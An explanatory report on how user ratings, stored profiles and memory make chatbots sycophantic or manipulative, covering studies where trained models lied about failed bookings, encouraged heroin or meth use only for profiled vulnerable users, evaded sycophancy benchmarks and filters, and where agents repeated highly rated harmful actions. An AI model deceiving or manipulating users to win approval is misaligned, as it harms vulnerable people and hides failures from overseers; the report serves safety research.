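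Replika has kept growing. *Are Chatbots Better Partners?* (Ellerton, 2026) cites the company's own count of more than 42 million registered users, which includes anyone who ever signed up. EconoTimes' *Replika Founder Opens Wabi's AI Assistant for Group Chats* reports that Kuyda opened a group-chat assistant to the public in October 2026 at another company, Wabi. Luka still runs Replika and has web pages offering an "AI girlfriend" and an "AI boyfriend". According to Tools.us.org's *Replika AI Companion*, a product listing checked in December 2026, free users get around 100 messages and a few selfies, while subscriptions start at $79.99 a year and the most expensive plan includes extra selfies each week. Luka therefore still has a financial reason for its chatbot to bring up pictures, whatever users' votes favor, though the listing doesn't say whether any are erotic.

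## Simulated users: a model that learns whom to manipulate

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) repeatedly trained a model on feedback from simulated users, which let them control who approved of what. Meta's heart experiment, by contrast, covered only one round of training, and Luka has not published a test of what users' votes taught Replika. The researchers started with Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024 that gave mostly safe answers. Within a few rounds, it was encouraging drug use and lying about failed bookings. When only 2% of users rewarded harmful replies, the model learned to give such replies to those users while treating the rest properly.

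### Training on simulated thumbs

In each round, the model held thousands of short conversations. Another language model played the user and rated each reply on a scale of 1 to 10 from the user's point of view. The researchers labeled the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, and ignored the rest. They didn't ask the simulated users for votes directly because language models were bad at voting as sparingly as people do.

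They then updated the model with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which learns from individual replies labeled good or bad and doesn't need pairs of replies to the same message. KTO makes good replies more likely and bad ones less likely, while limiting how far the model moves from a reference model. They used the updated model for the next round of conversations and kept training until the ratings stopped rising.

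KTO could reinforce only replies the model wrote, and at first the model rarely wrote harmful ones. But slightly more indulgent replies got slightly better ratings, and each round built on the last, much as in the escalation example.

### What the model learned in four settings

In the first experiments, every user gave feedback that a chatbot could exploit. The table shows the average rating before and after training.

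| Setting | What earned high ratings | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Supporting a harmful habit the user wanted to indulge | 4.3 | 8.6 |
| Booking help | Hiding that the booking had failed | 2.9 | 8.3 |
| Advice on risky actions | Encouraging a risk that the user then enjoyed | 8.4 | 9.5 |
| Political questions | Agreeing with the user's politics | 6.8 | 9.6 |

In a therapy-talk conversation, a chef who had once overdosed on heroin was nervous about a food critic's visit, and the trained model told him that a small hit was "a great idea". In booking help, the booking tool always returned an error that the user couldn't see. The model told one user that it had reserved a table for their anniversary, even though the error message included an instruction not to provide false information. When another user asked whether politics sometimes requires violence, the model enthusiastically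 agreed and praised Stalin.

Ratings rose least in the advice setting, because they were already high, but after training far more users went ahead with the risky action they were considering. Williams and colleagues plot this increase without giving the numbers. In one example, a user was thinking of skipping a dose of the medicine that stops the body from rejecting a transplanted organ, and the model replied that missing one dose probably wouldn't make much difference.

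Some of this behavior spread to other tasks. The model trained only on the advice setting also learned to lie about bookings, and its average rating for booking help rose from 2.9 to 7.7.

### When only 2% of users are vulnerable

Not everyone in a therapy-like conversation would reward encouragement to relapse, so Williams and colleagues created two kinds of user. Vulnerable users approved only when the chatbot endorsed the harmful behavior they were leaning toward. The others preferred replies that were compassionate but set boundaries and encouraged them to change, as Carroll explains in the talk *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*.

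Each conversation began with a memory note, like those some chatbots store, giving the user's age, job, problem, history and character traits. Vulnerable users had traits implying that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot, while other users' traits implied independence. The note didn't include how the user would vote, so the model had to learn from the thumbs how traits related to ratings.

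| Average rating from | Vulnerable users | Other users |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4.3 | 6.8 |
| After training with 2% vulnerable users | 6.5 | 7.1 |
| After training with only vulnerable users | 8.6 | 1.4 |

The model trained only on vulnerable users also gave harmful encouragement to everyone else, who rated it very poorly. The model trained with 2% vulnerable users pleased both groups more than before by tailoring its replies to each. For example, Mateo, a restaurant owner, had shouted at his staff and his wife. When the note described him as independent, the model praised him for recognizing the harm and suggested looking for the causes of his anger. When the note described him as gullible, the model called his staff and family "weak and incompetent" and told him to yell at them more often.

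A developer watching the overall average would have seen it rise from about 6.7 to 7.1. Only about a tenth of that rise came from the vulnerable users. The rest came from people who were getting better replies, so the rise would have looked like a modest and mostly genuine improvement.

In a blog post with the same title, the researchers report that vulnerable users were harmed almost as much when they were 2% of users as when they were a larger share. The ratings suggest the effect was somewhat weaker at 2%, since vulnerable users' ratings rose only half as much as when everyone was vulnerable. The researchers argue that the number of vulnerable users matters more than their share, just as a model can learn about Paris even if very little of its training data mentions the city. If so, a large service isn't protected by its size, since even 0.01% of 500 million users is 50,000 people.

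The trait "gullible" might have made it obvious whom to manipulate, so Williams and colleagues tried other cues. When the notes differed only in whether the user liked red or blue, the model learned to manipulate the users who liked red, and learned faster than with the original traits. They also removed the notes and made the two groups' opening messages hard or impossible to tell apart, so the model had to rely mainly on the user's next message. In these versions, 75% of conversations with vulnerable users became harmful, compared with 20% of those with other users.

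Half of the users in these follow-ups were vulnerable, so the model was penalized less for mistaking other users for vulnerable ones than it would be if vulnerable users were rare. With the same error rates and only 2% vulnerable users, about 93% of the people who got harmful replies would not be vulnerable, and their low ratings would train the model to stop giving such replies. Targeting a very small group therefore requires a clear cue, such as a stored profile.

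This was still pooled training, because every user talked to the same model. The profile only determined which of its learned behaviors appeared. In their preprint, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) compare this to a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only in response to a particular cue. Attackers usually plant backdoors on purpose, but ordinary votes created this one. They also say that users could accidentally train a harmful response to their own profiles, and predict that giving each user separate weights would make the problem worse.

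### Whether the model planned to manipulate

The researchers asked a version of the model trained with 10% vulnerable users to write out its reasoning before answering, to see how it justified its replies. One user, Pedro, was trying to stay off methamphetamine but feared losing his job if he couldn't stay awake. The model wrote a plan to present the drug as necessary and leave out its dangers when his profile contained the vulnerable traits, but to remind him of those dangers when the traits suggested he was independent.

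In its reasoning, the model usually presented the harmful advice as good for the user. In one test, according to the notes, thousands of doctors were certain the drug would kill the user, and the model reasoned that they were wrong. Williams and colleagues call this motivated reasoning, but they also warn that a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produces its answer. Their prompt also included repeated demands that the model explain its motives, which may have encouraged elaborate stories. Training produced manipulative replies, but the experiments don't establish that the model intended to manipulate anyone.

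### Why standard tests looked clean

Williams and colleagues also ran the trained models through public tests of sycophancy and toxicity, where lower scores are better. One sycophancy test measures how much a model's accuracy on quiz questions shifts when the user suggests or rejects an answer. Another measures how much more or less positive its feedback on an argument, poem or solution becomes when the user mentions liking, disliking or having written it. In the toxicity test, the model completes each of 400 unfinished sentences 25 times, and the score is how often at least one of the 25 completions is toxic.

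| Model | Quiz sycophancy | Feedback sycophancy | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy talk, all users vulnerable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy talk, 2% vulnerable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy talk, with added safety data | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Booking help | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Advice on risky actions | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| Political questions | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.15 |

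The model trained with 2% vulnerable users scored slightly better than the original, because nothing in the test questions indicated a vulnerable user. In a comment on the blog post, one of the researchers guessed that adding the vulnerable traits to every question would make the scores much worse.

Missing cues can't explain every clean test result. The booking model lied to every user, yet its scores didn't change at all. It lied by hiding a tool error, which a model can't do when answering a quiz question or completing a sentence.

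*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes a newer kind of test that looks for manipulation directly. People in the United States, Britain and India interacted with a model on public policy, finance or health, and the researchers measured how often the model used manipulative tactics and whether participants' beliefs and behavior changed. Such a test might have caught the model that gave risky advice. It would catch the model trained with 2% vulnerable users only if some participants showed the cues that model had learned.

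### Why safety training and filtering fell short

Williams and colleagues added examples of safe behavior to every round of training. Even when these made up as much as 75% of the data, harm fell only slightly in some settings and hardly at all in therapy conversations. But the benchmark scores improved (see table), so a developer who relied on them could have concluded that the safety data had worked.

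They also had GPT-4o-mini judge the conversations and remove harmful ones before the update. This often reduced the harm but didn't eliminate it. In therapy talk, the judge recognized most of the bad replies and eventually removed nearly every conversation, but the chatbot kept getting worse. Among the borderline replies that passed, the more indulgent ones still got better ratings, and the chatbot seems to have extended that pattern to replies far more extreme than any it had trained on.

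On booking tasks, the filter stopped the model from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to discourage users from booking at all. After failing to get information about a film festival, it told a user who was worried about subtitles that watching several subtitled films could be tiring. The judge had trouble recognizing this as harmful. A user who gives up on booking may also never learn there was an error. Counting the flagged conversations as thumbs-down instead of discarding them didn't reliably fix the problem either.

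### How realistic the experiment was

The same problems appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, so they weren't limited to Llama 3 8B. All of these models are far weaker than current ones. A stronger model might be better at recognizing vulnerable users, but it might also have safety training that is harder to undo.

The simulation also made exploitation easy. Vulnerable users consistently rewarded only validation of harmful plans, the booking tool never worked, and risky actions always turned out enjoyable. The main experiments had no competing reward, whereas Han and colleagues trained Meta AI on helpfulness and safety as well as hearts. The simulation's closest equivalent to a safety reward was treating flagged conversations as thumbs-down.

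The conversations lasted only one or two replies because training on longer ones was too unstable, and none of the scenarios focused on romance or sex. The results therefore cover sycophancy and deception, but not whether votes would teach a companion chatbot to escalate over a long conversation or make sexual advances.

Williams and colleagues answer that the result matters as long as a small minority votes this way. They argue that some users like hearing that they are right, vote before the harm appears, or can't see what the chatbot actually did, and that others may encourage bad behavior on purpose. Cheng and colleagues found evidence for the first reason in real people, and none of the personal traits they measured significantly changed participants' preference for a chatbot that took their side. But approving of someone's conduct in a quarrel is much milder than recommending heroin.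 If the taste for mild validation is this widespread, training is also less likely to teach a model to single out particular users for it.

The researchers also point to a man who wanted to kill Queen Elizabeth II and another who died by suicide, both after encouragement from companion chatbots. They note that both cases occurred on some of the few platforms publicly known to train on user feedback. They think engagement training could have produced the replies in the suicide case, which involved Chai, but they base this on comparing transcripts, which doesn't establish a cause.

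They did no experiments with real users, which would have been expensive and possibly unethical. Instead they cited Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2025), who asked people to check a model's answers under time pressure in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. Training made the model better at convincing these people but no better at the tasks. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) have since weakened that support. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they found that the model had seen so little of the stories it was asked about that about 88% of the questions were unanswerable, and that the reward model hadn't seen the stories at all. When they supplied the full stories and used a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%.

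Carroll led the simulated-user study, gave this talk on its findings, and advised the re-examination that weakened one piece of supporting evidence. The re-examination repeated only one of the original settings, without human participants. Its criticisms don't apply to the simulated-user experiments, and its position is still that training on user feedback has misled people in real products.

### Later experiments with newer models

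Two later studies test parts of the mechanism with newer models, though neither repeats the 2% experiment. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B to compete for an audience's approval with sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. Twenty simulated people chose between two versions of each message, and the model learned to imitate the winner. In one variant, it also learned to predict what the audience thought of both versions. The table shows the share of messages that another model judged to have each fault, before and after training with that variant.

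| Fault | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresenting a product | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Disinformation in a campaign | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Populist rhetoric in a campaign | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Encouraging harm on social media | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |

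El and Zou report a 188.6% increase in disinformation in Qwen's social media posts, from about 17 posts in 1,024 to about 49. Results got worse in nine of the ten comparisons, but disinformation in Llama's posts fell even though the audience liked them more.

The study compares trained models with untrained ones, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the audience's choices. Including a model trained on randomly chosen pitches would have shown whether fine-tuning alone had the same effect. Qwen's new sales pitches beat the old ones only about 50.5% of the time, so its increase in misrepresentation brought almost no extra approval. El and Zou also tested the trained Llama's pitches on real people, who preferred them to the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons. Approval from simulated users can therefore predict approval from real ones, at least for advertising.

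Praise can also weaken a model's safety when no user rewards harm, as Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) found in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*. In self-distillation, a model learns to respond without feedback the way it would have responded with it. They repeatedly trained Qwen3 14B this way on 20 harmful requests that it initially refused or answered safely. A simulated user accepted and praised the refusals. The model's compliance with harmful requests on a separate test nevertheless rose from 31% to as much as 64%. Training on randomly chosen harmless requests did not have this effect.

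No rating rewarded the model for complying, so it wasn't exploiting anyone's approval. Some of the harm in other experiments may likewise come from repeatedly training a model on its own replies, regardless of what users like. That can't fully explain the 2% experiment, though, because a general loss of safety would have affected the other 98% of users too.

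## Adapting to one user: profiles, memory and relationship scores

In the 2% experiment, pooled training made one model capable of manipulating people, and a stored note determined which users it manipulated. An app can also change only what it stores about one person, without changing the shared model. The man with the companion app would then get a more flirtatious character while everyone else's stayed the same. Researchers have measured how stored information changes a model's replies, but they know much less about what happens when a user's own reactions determine what the app stores.

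### What a stored profile does

Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models 3,298 test messages, each designed to elicit unwarranted agreement with a particular invented user. Before each message, they placed a one-paragraph profile, a conversation of 32,000 tokens (roughly 24,000 words), both or neither. They fixed all the text in advance, so every model answered the same messages and its answers couldn't change the conversation.

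| Text before the test message | Change in unwarranted agreement, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Matching profile | +6.97 |
| Matching profile, then a conversation with the same user | +3.53 |
| Matching profile, then a technical conversation | +2.42 |
| Personal conversation without a profile | +1.70 to +2.55 |
| Another user's profile | Little change |
| Technical conversation without a profile | −1.45 |

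A profile of the wrong person had little effect, so simply adding a profile doesn't explain the increase. But personal conversation raised agreement even when it came from a different user. Models seem to become more accommodating after personal conversation, and slightly less so after a long discussion of math, science and code.

The profile had less influence the further it was from the question. It added 6.97 points when it came directly before the question, 3.87 when a technical conversation separated them, and 1.82 when the conversation in between was with the same user. Text further back may carry less weight, and a long personal conversation already reveals much of what the profile contains. An app that inserts the profile again before every message would keep it where it has the most influence.

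All 14 models became more agreeable with the matching profile, but the increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini, so the choice of model can matter more than whether an app has a memory feature. The models were no more careful when the stakes were higher, since the profile added 6.99 points on high-stakes questions and 6.94 on medium-stakes ones. However, the users were synthetic and the messages invited agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues call the experiment a stress test, and the effect may differ in products whose memories are sparse or full of errors.

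Jain and colleagues used messages from 38 students, who had sent an average of 90 each over two weeks. They tested the models on ten personal conflicts adapted from Reddit posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong. They counted a reply as sycophantic only if it gave no hint that the user had done anything wrong. The increases are in percentage points.

| Model | Sycophantic without context | Added by the user's conversations | Added by a memory profile |
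|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

For three of the models, a short profile had a much larger effect than the conversations it summarized. The profile came with an instruction to personalize the reply, and Jain and colleagues suspect this instruction mattered more than the information about the user. If so, a developer could reduce sycophancy by rewording that one sentence, without deleting anything a user has told the chatbot. The result for Llama 4 Scout is less reliable, because the researchers had to exclude the 38% of students' conversations that made the model produce gibberish.

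The students also rated explanations of political topics. The explanations moved toward a student's own views by about a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale, but only when the model could infer those views. GPT 4.1 Mini inferred the politics of 71% of the students at least somewhat accurately, although few had set out to discuss politics with it.

### Advice, debate and repeated pushback

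Knowing more about a user doesn't always make a model give in. Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, compared replies from nine models with and without an invented profile of the user's age, job, education and personality. A judge model read both replies and picked the one that showed more of a given quality, so a result of 50% means the profile made no difference.

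The profile made replies more emotionally validating in 66% of comparisons on personal advice and more hedged in 70%. But the personalized reply accepted the user's framing of the problem more readily in only 27%. The models often used the person's traits to suggest another explanation for the problem. In disputes from the same Reddit forum that Jain and colleagues used, the profile didn't change how the models assigned blame. But in debates where the user disagreed with the model's position, the personalized reply was more open to the user's view in 73% of comparisons.

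The two studies of Reddit disputes seem to conflict, since Jain and colleagues found large increases in replies that excused the user. Kelley and Riedl chose traits at random and didn't tell the model how to use them, whereas Jain and colleagues used profiles drawn from students' real conversations, with an instruction to personalize. The measures also differ, since Jain and colleagues counted replies that found no fault, while Kelley and Riedl compared pairs of replies to see which blamed the user more.

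Kelley and Riedl then had one copy of Qwen3 235B defend a position for ten rounds while another copy argued against it. The defender gave in more often as the rounds went on, but knowing the challenger's profile didn't make it give in more. Arguments built on invented personal experience did, with the odds of abandoning the position roughly 2.4 times those with generic arguments in the regression. In a second test, the defender had to protect a user's long-term goal, such as avoiding injury, against what the user wanted at the moment, such as a harder workout. Personal arguments multiplied the odds of giving in by about 4.6.

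The ten-round tests used only one model, which played both sides. Still, the result suggests that a profile alone does less damage than a user who keeps bringing their own life into the argument, as companion apps encourage users to do.

### Memory that intrudes

Memory systems add another problem because the software has to choose which notes to retrieve. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,700 test questions based on the long conversation histories of 20 people. The questions check whether a chatbot drags personal details into unrelated answers, repeats itself or gives in to the user. Adding a memory system lowered a model's score by 26% to 61%.

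That range exaggerates the sycophancy problem. More than half of the questions measure repetition, and a model without memory scores almost perfectly on irrelevance because it has no personal details to bring up. The sycophancy questions are more informative. On false factual statements related to the user's profile, GPT-4o-mini scored 81 out of 100 without memory and between 38 and 44 with it. On moral and social dilemmas, where a low score means the model always takes the user's side, its score fell from 83 without memory to between 43 and 51 with it.

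The decline occurred partly because the memory systems returned notes even when they were irrelevant to the question, and the models then gave those notes more than twice as much attention as the question, after adjusting for length. For example, a companion that has stored "enjoys flirting" might retrieve that note when the user asks about his father's medication. The more elaborate systems, which build a picture of the user's personality, generally did worse overall than simple retrieval of past messages.

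### Reward models and weights for one person

All of these experiments test stored information, but none of them let a heart, a reroll or a complaint change what the system stored for next time. The pushback in the debates was a kind of reaction, but it affected only the conversation in which it occurred. To study how a person's reactions affect later conversations, researchers have to let those reactions change something the system keeps.

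A company could train a separate reward model for each person. If it also used that model to train a chatbot for that person alone, other people's votes would no longer dilute an unusual taste, such as that of the user who rerolls mild replies in the escalation example.

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, measured one drawback of this approach. They took a reward model that already judged safety and reasoning well and trained it further on one user's choices between replies. It became better at predicting that user's choices, but in two of the three datasets it became up to 20% worse at identifying the safer or better-reasoned of two replies. The researchers call this loss a "personalization tax".

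In one of those datasets, users differed only in how much expertise, detail and friendliness they wanted, so nobody had asked for unsafe replies. Training on any narrow set of examples can make a model lose earlier skills, which may explain part of the decline. The extra training did little harm in the third dataset, of real people's choices between summaries, but those people mostly agreed and there was little to personalize. The other two datasets are synthetic. The 7-billion-parameter model the reward models were built on dates from 2023, and the researchers tested the reward models without training a chatbot on them. A chatbot with other safeguards might lose less safety than its reward model.

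Personal reward models can also work better for users with unusual preferences. One simulated user's choices matched the majority's only a third of the time. The shared reward model served this user badly, while a personal one learned the user's preferences. Personal training also avoids imposing the majority's taste for warmth on someone who finds it irritating, which pooled training can do.

*One Adapts to Any* (2026), a paper on building reward models for individual users from little data, warns that a model trained only on a person's past feedback may amplify that person's extremes. It may also be easier to exploit, because accidental patterns are more likely in a few dozen votes than in millions. If a user gave most of their hearts late at night, the model could reward whatever the chatbot tends to write at that hour, whether or not the user likes it.

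Another option is to store a small set of weights for each user. *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?* (2026) describes the usual method, low-rank adaptation or LoRA. Part of a language model multiplies its input by a large table of numbers, W. LoRA freezes W and adds a correction:

W + s × B × A

Here A and B are much thinner tables than W, and s sets the strength of the correction. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With an inner dimension of 8, A and B together contain 65,536, or 0.4% as many, so a company can practically store a pair for each user.

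OPPU, a method that fits these tables separately for each person, applies the same correction to everything that person asks. If a man flirts with the chatbot in the evenings, the weights learned from those chats would also be active when he wants to talk about his father's illness. He could delete the line about flirting from a written profile, but he couldn't find its equivalent in 65,536 numbers. He would have to discard the whole correction, including everything else it encodes about him.

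### Agents that repeat what scored well

An agent (a model that carries out tasks with tools) can adapt to ratings without changing its weights. It stores what it did and how people rated the result, then consults those records when a similar task comes up. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when a bad action has high ratings in those records.

Researchers wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each contained a history of actions and feedback, followed by a new request for which the previously successful action was wrong. In a medical case, reassurance and deep breathing had worked before, so the agent offered them to a user who had been shot. Seven leading models of the time chose the harmful action in an average of 72% of cases. Without the stored records, none did. The cases were designed to elicit this mistake,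 so the percentage doesn't predict how often agents in use would fail, but the comparison shows that the stored records caused the failures.

The researchers also simulated 100 rounds of customer service and tested the agent every ten rounds. Its behavior stayed stable until round 60, when its safety collapsed. Between rounds 50 and 60, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and it then began to treat refunds as a way to earn high ratings. A single stored rating was apparently enough to cause this change, whereas the slight preference in the escalation example needed many rounds of training to have a large effect.

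Telling the models to treat memories as references rather than rules reduced the harmful choices to 51%, so uncritical reliance on the records was only part of the problem. Memory can also weaken safety without user approval. After a coding agent stored strategies from ordinary programming tasks, its refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 99% to 54%.

Shao and colleagues didn't follow a particular user. But a personal assistant that stored its ratings this way would collect them all from one person, and if that person always rated reassurance highly, the assistant could learn to reassure. Someone who found the record that caused this could delete it, which is easier than repairing the model's weights.

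### Learning from one person's replies

The newest methods need no votes. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, update the model after each of the user's messages. The model first replies normally. Once the user has answered, the system shows the model that answer and calculates how likely each word of the original reply would have been if the model had known what was coming:

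signal for a word = log(probability knowing the user's answer ÷ probability without it)

Words that become less likely get a negative signal, and training makes the model use them less. If a user responds to a draft email with "Rewrite in a formal, professional tone", words like "Hey" and "Quick" get strongly negative signals, and future drafts become more formal.

A language model simulated a user who preferred concise, casual answers for beginners. After 50 interactions, a judge preferred the adapted model's replies to the original's more than 85% of the time, and after 200, more than 95%. When the simulated user reversed the preference after 250 interactions, the model soon adapted, which suggests that it can adjust to people who change their minds, provided that their messages show it.

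Unrelated follow-ups, such as a sudden arithmetic question, produced almost no signal. The method should therefore learn less from mere continuation than Chai's reward did, since Chai counted almost any further message in a reply's favor. But if the man answers a flirtatious line from his companion with one of his own, his answer probably makes the companion's line look more likely in hindsight, and the update would reinforce it without any feedback from him beyond the conversation itself.

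The experiments covered style, and the simulated users didn't try to steer the model toward sex, delusion or flattery. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that users could reward misleading or rule-breaking replies through repeated interaction, and that their method can't distinguish harmless signals from harmful ones. They also show that, under idealized assumptions, the method maximizes the user's hidden reward, so it would learn to validate a user who wants validation.

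*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains personal agents while people use them. A judge model reads the user's next message and scores the agent's previous action as +1, 0 or −1, treating asking again as dissatisfaction and thanks as approval. If the message contains a correction, the judge also turns it into a short hint for training. The agent adapted to simulated users from various professions within about 10.3 sessions, faster than agents that relied on memory. When the server trains one model on several people's messages, the training is pooled again.

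The judge can misread an irritated reply, just as a developer can misread a thumbs-down. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) describes a further problem with agents that offer help unprompted. An agent gets feedback when a user rejects a suggestion, but when it makes no suggestion, it gets no feedback on whether the user needed help. Rewarding accepted suggestions therefore favors offering help when it is easy for the user to say yes.

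*Hypotheses-Guided Self Distillation for Continual Personalization* (2026) adds a step between the user's messages and training. The system keeps an explicit set of hypotheses about what the user prefers, revises them as it goes, and uses them to guide the updates. If a product showed these hypotheses to the user, he could correct "wants flirting" to "wants flirting when he starts it" before the hypothesis shaped the next update.

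### Relationship scores

A company can also write a rule that makes a chatbot more intimate the more someone uses it. In 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, added animated companions to its Grok chatbot for paying subscribers, including Ani, a "goth anime girl". According to Social Media Today, users had to reach a certain relationship level before Ani would switch to sexual content. MediaPost's *xAI's Chatbot 'Companions' Raise Safety, Moderation Concerns* quotes xAI's instructions, which described the character as "codependent" and told it to "be explicit and initiate". Its sexual language was to become more extreme after enough engagement.

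Developers design this escalation into the app. The software changes the model's instructions when a counter passes a threshold, so the model doesn't have to learn that a user likes sexual content. Suppose each friendly message earns one point and sexual content begins at 50. A subscriber who sends ten friendly messages a day reaches the threshold on the fifth day, whether they want romance or are just being polite. If the app also gives points for unfriendly messages, someone who spends the week arguing with the character can reach it too.

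Like Luka's removal of erotic role-play, such a change isn't persona drift, because the developer planned it. One advantage of the rule over learned behavior is that an outside auditor with access to the settings could try the character at each level and see exactly where its boundaries change. This test wouldn't work on weights trained on months of conversation, because they have no levels to set.

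Replika's planned Relationship Bond would also have used the score to guide later training. Such a score could combine both mechanisms, because the rule would make the character more intimate with approving users, and training could then teach the model that intimacy leads to approval.

The design is riskier where age checks are weak. Common Sense Media (2026), which reviews technology for families, tested Grok with accounts for ages 13 to 17 and rated its overall risk "Unacceptable", citing poor age verification and failing content moderation. Its review describes some of Grok's companions as explicitly designed for romantic or sexual interaction. The rating covers the whole chatbot, including its image and video tools, so it doesn't measure the effect of relationship levels.

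### What happens to one person's vote

Disclosures by OpenAI, Meta, Chai and Luka about votes and rerolls mostly concern shared models, but they don't rule out also using a person's feedback to personalize that person's replies. Companies do personalize assistants using other behavior. Jain and colleagues note that Google's Gemini can draw on a user's web search history and that the Meta AI app tailors replies using activity on Facebook and Instagram. An Instagram like could therefore influence Meta AI's replies even if a thumbs-up in the chatbot didn't.

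A researcher outside the company could test whether votes directly affect the replies an account gets. They would open many pairs of new accounts, because replies vary by chance, and send both accounts in each pair the same messages. One account would upvote every flattering reply and the other would downvote every one. Both would then start a new chat and ask the same questions. If the upvoting accounts consistently got more flattery, the votes must have changed something specific to each account, since both would be using the same shared model. Repeating the test with memory turned off would show whether the effect depended on memory. The researcher would also have to check that the company wasn't giving the accounts different versions of the chatbot in an A/B test.

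### Following real users over months

No published study appears to have tracked both real users' reactions and their chatbot's persona for months. *Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) proposes a conceptual framework for how the two might interact. In this framework, the chatbot adopts whatever manner keeps the user engaged, the user's feedback refines that manner, and later replies rely more on the chatbot's earlier guesses about the user than on the latest message. Testing this would require records of both the user's reactions and the chatbot's persona.

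*Tailored to you* (2026) compared chatbots personalized through memory or a survey with an unpersonalized one over several sessions. Users' ratings of how appropriate the replies were stayed flat and didn't differ between the groups, and neither form of personalization increased regret about what people had shared or decided. This is mildly reassuring, but people may not notice a gradual change, just as participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments didn't seem to recognize flattery.

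*From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026) recorded both ratings and messages during 14 days with an emotional support chatbot. Helpfulness ratings rose from 4.94 in the first week to 5.14 in the second, while messages got about 4.3% shorter each day, which compounds to roughly 44% by the last day. The rise in ratings doesn't show whether users had learned how little they needed to explain or were disclosing less, as Zhu and colleagues suspected in their simulations of Ash.

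Other researchers have examined what companion chatbots write. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) analyzed 145 transcripts donated by users of Replika and Character.AI, along with weekly conversations between 110 people and a chatbot that remembered them for four weeks. The donated transcripts don't record how users or companies configured the characters, so a change in tone could come from an edited character description. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) tracked how people perceived a chatbot they also talked to weekly.

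The longer studies contain less detail or address other questions. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed Character.AI users twice, about a year apart, to study their well-being. Of 1,182 people, 439 answered the second survey, and 108 of those had stopped using chatbots. People whose companion changed for the worse may be among those who left. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), which also studied well-being, collected 464,687 messages from 237 Character.AI users, an average of nearly 2,000 per person. Histories this long could reveal a change in persona, but linking it to reactions would also require the discarded replies, the votes and whatever the app had stored at each point.

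Even with complete records, researchers would have to separate the effects of model updates from changes specific to one user. Meta tested eight new versions of its character model in about eight months, so a user followed for half a year might talk to several of them. Researchers could regularly ask the user's account and a new account on the same model version the same questions. A change that appeared in both would come from the shared model, and a growing difference between them would come from what the app had stored about that user. To find out whether the user's reactions had caused the difference, researchers would also need the app to ignore reactions from some randomly chosen accounts.

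## Guardrails that keep personalization

The man with the companion app may well want the character to keep flirting. But he doesn't want it to flirt when he asks about his father's illness, and other users don't want flirtation that the model learned from him and people like him. No single guardrail covers all of this, because each one addresses only some of the ways user reactions change the persona.

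### Limiting what pooled reactions can teach

The simplest limit is a KL penalty against a fixed reference model. In the escalation example, it held escalating replies to 7.3%, compared with 75% without it. But the penalty also slows changes that users would welcome, and it doesn't remove any flattery already in the reference model.

A developer can also cap the weight on user reactions. Meta's heart experiment supports this, since the obvious reward hacking appeared only at the higher weight. But a cap on the weight doesn't cap the effect. If w is the weight and Δ is the difference in predicted approval between two replies, one round of training against a fixed reference multiplies the odds of the more popular reply by

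exp(w × Δ / β)

With w = 0.1 and β = 0.5, a difference of 2 points gives a factor of about 1.5. A difference of 10 points gives 7.4, which is enough to raise the share of escalating replies from 5% to 28% in one round. The developer can prevent this by also limiting the approval score to between −1 and 1, so that Δ never exceeds 2. The score then can't reflect the difference between replies users adore and replies they merely like, but extreme scores are often errors anyway.

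Neither limit helps if the company later uses the same reactions to choose among finished models. OpenAI chose its HH version partly because users came back to it more often, and a cap used during training doesn't affect that choice. Meta's 65% ceiling on win rates does restrict each release, but small changes in the same direction can still add up across releases.

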